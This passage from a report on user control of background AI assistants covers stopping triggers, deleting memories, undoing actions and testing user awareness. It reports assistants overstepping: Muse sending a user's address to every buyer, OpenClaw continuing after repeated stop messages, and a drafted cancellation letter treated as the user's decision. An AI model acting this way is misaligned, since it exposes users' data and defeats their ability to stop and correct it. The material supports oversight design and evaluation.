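| Stop the current run | The work in progress | The trigger, so the next run starts on time; app access; saved notes; anything already sent |
| Pause or delete the trigger | Later runs from that trigger | A run already under way; all other triggers; app access; saved notes |
| Withdraw access to an app | New reading and actions through that connection | Copies of the app's contents in chats, files and memory; triggers; other connections that hold the same information |
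| Correct or delete a memory | Use of that note in later runs | The chat or email it came from; triggers; app access; drafts based on the note |
| Reverse an outside effect | The effect, if reversal is still possible | Whatever caused it, so the same thing can happen again |

ChatGPT has separate controls for apps, memory, chats and scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, turning memory off or deleting a conversation does not disconnect an app, and disconnecting an app does not delete chats, saved files or memories. Scheduled tasks keep running when users turn off "Suggested prompts", even though that setting sounds as if it would make ChatGPT less active. In a workplace, syncing set up by an administrator can continue for other authorised users after one employee disconnects their account.

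If the user doesn't know which trigger is responsible, withdrawing access is the quickest broad measure. Once they disconnect their email, no run can open the inbox through that connection, whatever started it. But the morning briefing and the summary of the landlord's emails will stop working too.

### Deletion and reset in dots

The day after dots launched, Southern reported, citing OpenAI's help pages, that disconnecting an app did not erase what a dot had already saved. Users could reset the dot, but this deleted its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks all at once.

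The restriction on individual memories that Southern reported was still in place in December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), based on a check of the help pages on 3 December, quotes OpenAI as saying users "cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". To make sure a dot forgot one remark about a gym, a user would therefore have to lose everything else it had learned. They could instead tell the dot that the remark was out of date, but couldn't see whether the correction had replaced the old note or been stored alongside it.

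It is unclear whether the reset still exists. Xcelcor lists "Pause" and "Delete" in a dot's menu but doesn't mention a reset. A reviewer should check this on a test account, along with whether deleting a dot also removes its memories and scheduled tasks.

A dot also shares memories with ChatGPT. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not delete what the dot already has, so a remark could remain in the dot after the user has cleared it from ChatGPT. To test this, a reviewer can tell ChatGPT an invented fact, such as the name of a pet tortoise, and check that the dot can repeat it. The reviewer can then delete the fact and its chat from ChatGPT and ask the dot again over the next few days.

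Pausing a dot may also leave some of its work running. Tom's Guide warns that users may have to stop separately scheduled tasks individually, along with any work the dot has handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex.

Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with a saved login once the user approves. A dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many visits. To sign it out sooner, the user has to clear the site's cookies in ChatGPT's "Cloud browser" settings. Disconnecting their email and password manager probably wouldn't sign the dot out of the gym's website, for example, because it doesn't need the password again while the session lasts.

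The Privacy Center for dots may not have added any way to delete memories, since Xcelcor found that the help pages still listed the restriction a day after OpenAI announced the center. ChatGPT already had a general Privacy Center, which India TV News' *ChatGPT Privacy Center rolling out soon* describes as a guide to existing settings. If the version for dots works the same way, it will help users find the controls but won't let them remove a single note.

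### Correcting memory in ChatGPT and OpenClaw

Users have more control over memory in ChatGPT itself, and more still in OpenClaw.

| | ChatGPT's memory summary | OpenClaw's memory files |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary sorted by category, which may omit details | The full text |
| How to correct an item | Type a correction, overwrite a passage, or choose "Don't mention this again" where available | Edit the line |
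| How to delete an item | Remove it from the summary and delete every source that contains it | Delete the line and any daily note that repeats it |
| How a deleted item can return | From a regular or archived chat, a file or a connected app | From a daily note, through a search or the nightly consolidation |

Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) describes the ways to correct ChatGPT's summary. Users can also delete the whole summary and turn memory off in one step, but the original chats remain. Exame advises people who want to remove a detail completely to delete both the memory and the conversation it came from. That may not be enough, because OpenAI's Memory FAQ also lists archived chats, files in the user's library and connected apps as places to clear. To remove the gym remark, the user would have to think of the chat about household spending, any later chat that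 mentioned it, and perhaps a budget spreadsheet they had uploaded.

Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, warns that the profile can include things the user never typed. If ChatGPT inferred from several conversations that someone had lost interest in exercise, no single message would contain the claim, so the user couldn't remove it by finding and deleting one chat. Correcting the summary works better, provided that the inference appears there.

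In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes unwanted references less common but does not delete the information, according to a June 2026 post on longform.social. It suits a user who just doesn't want the assistant to bring up the gym at breakfast. A user who wants the assistant to stop acting on the information needs to delete it, because it might still affect what ChatGPT looks up.

Deletion may also not take effect immediately, so a user who deletes a memory at 6:50 might still find it in the 7:00 briefing. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, writes that a memory summary can outlast a deleted chat by 30 days. But OpenAI's FAQ uses the 30-day figure for how long it may keep logs of deleted saved memories, and for information from past chats after a user turns off "Reference chat history". Neither rule means that a memory will disappear 30 days after its chat is deleted,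 so the user has to delete the memory itself.

With OpenClaw, the user can search the files for "gym". They should search the daily notes as well as MEMORY.md, because the nightly job promoted the remark from a daily note and might do so again. The job may also have merged the remark into a broader entry, such as "Wants to cut monthly costs, including fitness", which a search for "gym" would miss. A reviewer can delete the line from MEMORY.md, leave the daily note in place, and check after several nights whether the line has returned.

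OpenClaw saves a copy of MEMORY.md before each nightly rewrite, so the user can recover an entry that the rewrite removed by mistake. This also means that a remark deleted for privacy may still be on the computer.

### Expiry dates, automatic pausing and renewal

Users won't clean up every old task and permission, so a product can make some expire automatically. Each way of doing this can also stop something useful.

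| Control | What it prevents | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A forgotten task that runs for years | The task ends before the event it was waiting for |
| Automatic pause after inactivity | Work whose results nobody reads | A quiet but important watch stops unnoticed |
| Periodic renewal of permission | Actions under consent the user has forgotten | More questions, which the user may approve without reading |

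The right expiry date depends on the task. A birthday reminder like OpenAI's example needs none, because the birthday recurs every year. A parcel watch should end after perhaps two weeks, which would limit it to 336 hourly checks even if the delivery email never came. If the parcel arrives after that, the user will miss the news unless the assistant sends a last message such as "I've stopped checking for your parcel. Continue for another week?"

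Memories can expire too, but passing wishes and lasting facts need different expiry periods. If a product deleted any note that the user hadn't restated for 12 months, "Wants to cancel gym membership", saved on 12 March, would still be there in September, while a nut allergy the user mentioned once would be gone by the following spring. If wishes expired after three months, the gym note would have disappeared on 12 June, eight days before the nightly job promoted it. An allergy should stay until the user changes it.

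Automatic pausing is riskier. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT pauses scheduled tasks if the user goes inactive, but someone waiting for a rare security alert may look inactive while relying completely on the task. A reviewer should find out what counts as activity, especially whether reading a task's results by email does. The product should warn the user before pausing a task, through a channel they still use. Otherwise they may discover the pause only by chance, as happened with the ChatGPT task that turned out to be disabled.

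With renewal, the user must confirm a permission again after a set time. A user with 12 standing permissions would get 48 questions a year if each were renewed every three months, and 144 if each were renewed monthly. A reminder before the assistant uses a permission for the first time in months seems better, because the user sees a real action and can judge whether they still want it. It also avoids questions about permissions the assistant never uses.

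Renewing permissions on a schedule would not have helped Matt Robb, the YouTuber whose Muse gave out his home address. According to his later explanation, reported in Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, he had asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, and it prepared a message that included the pickup address. Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time" but thought Muse would still check with him before sharing the address. Muse sent it to everyone who made an offer.

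Muse had been available for only a few weeks, so a three-monthly renewal would have come too late. A narrower permission could have prevented the mistake, such as one that covered a single buyer or applied only after Robb had accepted an offer. The button could also have stated the consequence, with a label such as "Send my address to every buyer without asking".

### A stop control that works from any device

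A user may be on a train when they learn that an assistant on their home computer is deleting email. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*, reports that ChatGPT's Scheduled page is available on web and mobile. The page covers the triggers for scheduled tasks, but a reviewer should also start a long run on one device and try to stop it from another.

When a user presses stop, program code should halt the run and refuse any further tool calls, whether or not the model has processed a stop message. If the phone only sends the model a message that says "stop", the run ends only if the model follows it. Summer Yue's messages did not stop OpenClaw.

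Even an enforced stop can't reach an offline computer, where the assistant may still be changing files. The phone should therefore show "Stopping" until the computer confirms that the run has ended. The reviewer can test this by disconnecting the computer from the internet and pressing stop on the phone.

Stopping a task halfway can also cause harm. If the user stops the assistant after it has cancelled one hotel but before it has booked another, they have nowhere to stay. After a stop, the screen should list what the assistant finished, what it didn't finish, and which triggers are still active. A general pause needs a resume date or a reminder, because someone who pauses everything for a quiet weekend may forget to turn the landlord summary back on.

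### Undoing what has already happened

Products can use one "Undo" button for actions that vary greatly in how reversible they are. An assistant can usually move an archived newsletter back to the inbox. If it has cancelled a gym membership, it can only ask the gym to reinstate the membership, and the gym may refuse or charge a joining fee. If it has sent somebody the user's address, it can ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't make them forget the address.

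Tom's Guide gives two examples of actions that look easy to reverse: cancelling a doctor's appointment and giving up an old subscription rate that new customers can't get. The user can book or subscribe again, but perhaps not for the same day or at the same price. An undo button should therefore describe what it will do. The assistant may be able to carry out "Move back to 3:00" on the user's own calendar, while "Ask the clinic for the old slot" makes clear that somebody else has to agree.

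The same article distinguishes between finding a refund policy, submitting a refund request and receiving the refund. Similarly, an assistant that has emailed the gym to reverse a cancellation has only made a request. Instead of "cancellation reversed", it should report "Asked the gym to reinstate your membership. No reply yet" and keep the item open until the gym confirms.

To restore something exactly, the assistant has to record its state before making the change. It also needs to check whether the user has edited the item since. If the assistant moved an appointment from 3:00 to 4:00 and the user later added a phone number to the entry, undo should restore the time and keep the number. Users should also be able to reverse all the changes from one run together, so they don't have to restore, say, 200 newsletters one at a time.

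For messages and cancellations, a delay is more useful than an undo button. The assistant could prepare the letter to the gym at 7:00, notify the user, and hold the letter until the evening, even if it has permission to send it. Holding the letter would be a problem if the deadline were noon, so the user needs a way to send it at once. The delay also gives little protection if the user misses the notice.

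### Ending the messages about the gym

Suppose the assistant responds to the higher fee by drafting a cancellation letter and saving it in the user's email drafts. The user deletes the note "Wants to cancel gym membership" but doesn't change the draft or the 7:00 briefing. The next morning's briefing includes the line "Your letter to the gym hasn't gone out yet."

The user deleted the note, but the assistant had already written "I wish to cancel my membership" in a draft in the user's name. The draft is stronger evidence than the note was, because a later run may take it for the user's own decision. That run could then save a new note that is firmer than the one the user deleted.

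The following order should end the behaviour without giving up the briefing:

1. Stop any current run. Then pause the briefing, the half-hourly check and the research between tasks. If the clean-up takes ten minutes, there is a one in three chance that a half-hourly check would otherwise start in the middle of it and save the gym note again.
2. Check whether the letter has gone out. If it has, contact the gym immediately, before dealing with the memory.
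3. Refuse any pending request to send the letter, and delete the draft.
4. Delete the remaining notes about the gym, including the one about the fee and the daily note of 12 March. If the product can draw on old chats, delete the chat that contains the remark too.
5. Look for a standing permission that covers the gym, such as "keep on top of my subscriptions", and narrow or withdraw it.
6. Leave the nightly consolidation on, and search the memory again in the morning. If the note has returned, a source is still there.
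7. Run the briefing once by hand. If the gym appears only as an ordinary bill, resume the briefing, then the other triggers one at a time.

The user misses one scheduled briefing. They don't need to disconnect their email, and the gym's next invoice can still appear among the other bills.

If the assistant is a dot, the user can't complete the fourth step for the dot's own memories. They can tell the dot that they are keeping the gym membership, then check whether the next few briefings mention the gym. If it keeps coming up, they may have to reset the dot, where that option exists, and set up the briefing and their other tasks again.

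## Testing whether users are aware

An evaluator can test whether users know what their assistant does by asking them what it did in the past week and checking their answers against its log. This would have revealed the mistake of the user who blamed the gym paragraph on a promotional email.

### A recognition test

The evaluator needs people who already use the assistant with their own accounts and who agree to share its records. The consent form has to mention the records, so it should also cover other data, such as ordinary chats, to avoid drawing attention to background work. The test has five steps:

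1. Collect a week of background actions from logs written by program code, and compare them with the connected accounts' access logs. If the assistant's log misses an action, the evaluator will mark a correct answer as wrong.
2. Sort the actions by consequence, in the same order as for notices: high for changes to outside accounts, medium for changes to memory and low for reading. Move an action up a level if it is hard to undo.
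3. Draw the same number from each level. A purely random draw would consist mostly of quiet checks and could easily miss the one calendar change.
4. Write an equal number of false items for each level. These are actions the assistant could have taken with this user's accounts but didn't, in the same style and detail as the real ones.
5. With the assistant closed, ask whether it did each of these things in the past seven days without a new request, and how confident the user is. Only then go back to the items they accepted and ask what caused each one and how to stop it happening again.

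A few items for the user in the example might look like this:

| Item | Level | Did it happen? | Cause | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved your dentist's appointment to 4:00 | High | Yes | The half-hourly check found an email from the clinic | Block calendar changes, or disable the check |
| Replied to your landlord about the boiler | High | No | | |
| Saved a note that your gym fee has gone up | Medium | Yes | The 7:00 briefing matched an invoice with an old remark | Delete the gym notes and their sources |
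| Saved a note that you plan to move house | Medium | No | | |
| Searched your inbox for a delivery email | Low | Yes | The parcel watch | Delete it on the task page |

Two people should sort the actions separately and then settle their differences. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of double review on 100 real programming sessions in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, and the reviewers ended up agreeing on 93. They were building a test of whether AI monitors can pick out the decisions a user ought to check, and they identified those decisions from users' later objections. An evaluator could likewise check which background actions other users have reversed or complained about, though this misses the actions nobody noticed.

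An open question about causes is better than a list of options, because the list would suggest answers. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a study in which participants explained aloud what an agent had done and why. The researchers then coded whether each explanation named a step, a mechanism, an error or a particular cell. For a background run, the evaluator should score the trigger and the contribution from memory separately, because a user who says "the morning briefing did it" has the trigger right but would still delete the wrong thing.

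The evaluator should tell users before the test that some items are invented, and tell them which ones straight afterwards. Otherwise a user may act on an invented item, for example by ringing their landlord to apologise for an email that doesn't exist.

### Why the list needs false items

Without false items, a user who answered yes to everything would get a perfect score. Users who believe their assistant is always busy would also do well without knowing what it did last week.

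McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, dealt with the same problem in military exercises by giving people true and false statements about the battlefield. He scored the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to say yes or no. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The usual measure of the ability is called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

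d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose users of one assistant recognise 42% of real actions and wrongly accept 18% of false ones. These figures and those for the second product in the table are invented.

| | Real actions recognised | False actions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
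| Product A | 42% | 18% | −0.202 − (−0.915) = 0.71 |
| Product B | 70% | 45% | 0.524 − (−0.126) = 0.65 |

A d′ of zero would mean that users accept real and false actions equally often. At 0.71, under the theory's standard assumptions, a user who saw one real and one false action side by side would pick the real one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Users of product A therefore know only a little about what their assistant did.

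Product B looks far better if the evaluator counts only real actions, but that is because its users say yes more often. They are slightly worse at telling what happened. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. In its test, an agent must act on a proposal the user accepted and ask about one the user ignored. It gets credit only if it does both, so an agent that always acts scores nothing.

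The evaluator should also calculate d′ separately for each level of consequence, because a user can recognise every inbox search but miss the one cancelled appointment. Comparing confidence ratings with accuracy shows whether users overestimate their awareness. With equal numbers of real and false items, product A's users answer 62% correctly. If their average confidence is 80%, they are overconfident by 18 percentage points and may see no reason to look at the log.

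### Asking about work that has already finished

Testing people's awareness against a record comes largely from aviation. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for pilots in flight simulators. A researcher freezes the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the current situation, such as where the enemy aircraft are. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so nobody has to judge how aware the pilot seems.

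*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. In the others, researchers commonly asked questions only at the end of a trial or combined all the answers into one score.

The first of these departures is hard to avoid with background work. The user is asleep or at work when the assistant acts, so there is no task to freeze, and the evaluator has to ask about the past. A wrong answer could mean that the user never found out or that they forgot. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can question some users within hours of an action and others several days later, at times they can't predict. It also helps to record whether a notice reached the user and whether they opened it before being questioned. If the assistant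 moved an appointment at 3 a.m. and the evaluator asks at 6 a.m., the user hasn't had a fair chance to learn about it.

Blanking the screen is also a stricter test than ordinary life, because users can normally look things up. The evaluator can therefore repeat the questions the user missed with the assistant open and time how long the user takes to find each answer. Another aviation method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, works in roughly this way, with the displays left on. If users remember little but can find any action in 20 seconds, the product has a different problem than if they can't find it at all.

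Asking users about background work also changes what they know. A pilot in a combat simulation already knows to watch for enemy aircraft, but a user who is asked whether the assistant rewrote its memory last night may learn from the question that the assistant can do this, and might then check the log every day.

A study of programmers gives some idea of how large such an effect could be. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants resolved 10 of 36 defects (27.8%) in the first round. They then saw how their first three solutions had really performed, and in the second round they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%). The study had no control group, so practice may explain part of the rise.

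The extra vigilance may not last, either. Participants caught 12 of 24 planted defects that came directly after a failure the checks had flagged, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, but the result is a reason not to assume that one round of questions keeps users alert for months.

The simplest precaution is to question each person only once. If the evaluator wants to follow a product over time, they can question half the users in the first week and everybody in the fourth. Any difference between the two halves in the fourth week is then an estimate of the effect of the earlier questions.

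### How many users the test needs

Suppose 40% of users recognise a consequential action with the current interface, and the designer hopes a new one will raise this to 60%. If each user gets one real item, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which limits the risk of reporting a difference that is due to chance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The total is 190 people. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. These figures cover only the real actions. The evaluator also needs false items to check that users of the new interface aren't just saying yes more often.

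Answers from the same person tend to be correlated, so testing ten people per group on ten real items each gives less information than testing 95 people per group on one item each. Someone who reads the daily digest will recognise most of the items, and someone who has muted it will miss most of them. In the extreme case where each user knows either everything or nothing, ten answers from one user contain no more information than one.

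The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per user and ρ measures how alike one user's answers are, from 0 to 1. With ten items and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the evaluator needs about 27 users per group. That is still far fewer than if each user answered only one item, but an evaluator who stopped at ten users would be far less likely to detect the improvement than they thought.

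When Dissanayake and colleagues compared 12 of 24 with 1 of 11, treating every task as independent gave a p-value of 0.023. Accounting for the same people having done several tasks raised it to 0.046, barely below the usual 0.05 threshold. Items also vary in difficulty, and participants resolved the planted defect in only 8% of attempts at the hardest task but 75% at the easiest. Two interfaces should therefore be tested with items of similar difficulty, and a handful of items can't represent everything an assistant does.

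### Discovery, stopping and time spent

Recognition a week later doesn't reveal whether the user found out in time, could do anything about it, or had to spend half the day reading notices. Three further measures cover this:

| Measure | When to start and stop counting | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | From a consequential action until the user reacts to it, for example by asking about it or reversing it | The median for all users, and the share who found out while reversal was still easy |
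| Stopping success | From the request to stop an action until the user says they have finished | The share whose action really stopped, and what else they switched off |
| Time spent on notices | Each day, including the time to return to what the user was doing | Minutes per user per day |

Average discovery time is misleading if it leaves out users who didn't notice the action. If 8 of 20 users notice a moved appointment within an hour and the other 12 don't notice it all week, the average for those who noticed is under an hour, but the median for all 20 is more than a week. Opening a notice doesn't prove that the user discovered the action, because people clear notices without reading them. If no suitable action occurs naturally, the evaluator can have the assistant move a practice appointment, provided the user has agreed to such tests in general.

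To test whether users can stop something the assistant does, the evaluator can ask the user to make sure it never brings up the gym again but keeps sending the briefing. The user works on their own device without help. The evaluator then checks the assistant's triggers and memory, and waits for at least one nightly rewrite and one more briefing. A user who unsubscribes from the gym's emails will report success but fail the test, while one who disconnects their inbox will succeed but lose the landlord summaries.

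A user's correct explanation of how to stop something can't replace this exercise. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Some users who know that a note must be deleted will fail to find all its copies, and others will get the right result by trying every switch.

The evaluator should report the time users spend reading notices alongside recognition, because a designer can raise recognition for a while by sending more notices. If one interface reaches 60% recognition with 25 minutes of notices a day and another reaches 55% with three minutes, most people would be better off with the second. A trial should also last several weeks, since users may read everything in the first few days and very little afterwards.

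Discovery times have to be measured before the recognition test, because users learn from the test what to look for. The stopping exercise should come last.

### Why ratings and logs are poor substitutes

Satisfaction surveys miss unwanted actions that users never learn about, though they are cheaper than awareness tests. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study were impressed by agents they struggled to understand.

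Ratings of trust or confidence have a similar weakness. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how sure they were that their finished code met all the requirements. Participants failed to resolve a planted defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that people's ratings of their own awareness also mostly show little or no correlation with tests like SAGAT, and may reflect confidence and workload instead. In one of the studies it covers, these ratings correlated positively with people's confidence and negatively with their accuracy.

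Self-ratings can still help when the evaluator compares one person's ratings across tasks. Among the 16 programmers who caught one planted defect and missed the other, most rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But a rating of 4 from one person and 3 from another didn't show which of them had checked more.

A log shows only that users could find out what the assistant did, and smart-speaker owners rarely looked at theirs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that having someone in charge of oversight doesn't make the oversight reliable. Counting how often users open the log is slightly better evidence, though a user who opens it may either understand an action or give up looking for it.

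Published evaluations of agents use parts of this test. Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether people caught planted errors, and the spreadsheet study combined explanations with counts of the problems that users found and fixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closer to testing an absent user, because participants checked an agent's work after it had finished. However, they all worked for a large technology firm and knew there was something to check. *Morae* (2025), which tests an agent that pauses to let its user make choices, reports a score for "Awareness of Actions". The score averaged 6.20 for Morae and 4.90 for OpenAI's Operator, but users rated themselves.

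In all four studies, people worked with or reviewed an agent during a session arranged for the study. An evaluator who wants to know how many users notice what their assistant did in the background will have to adapt these methods and collect data from everyday use.
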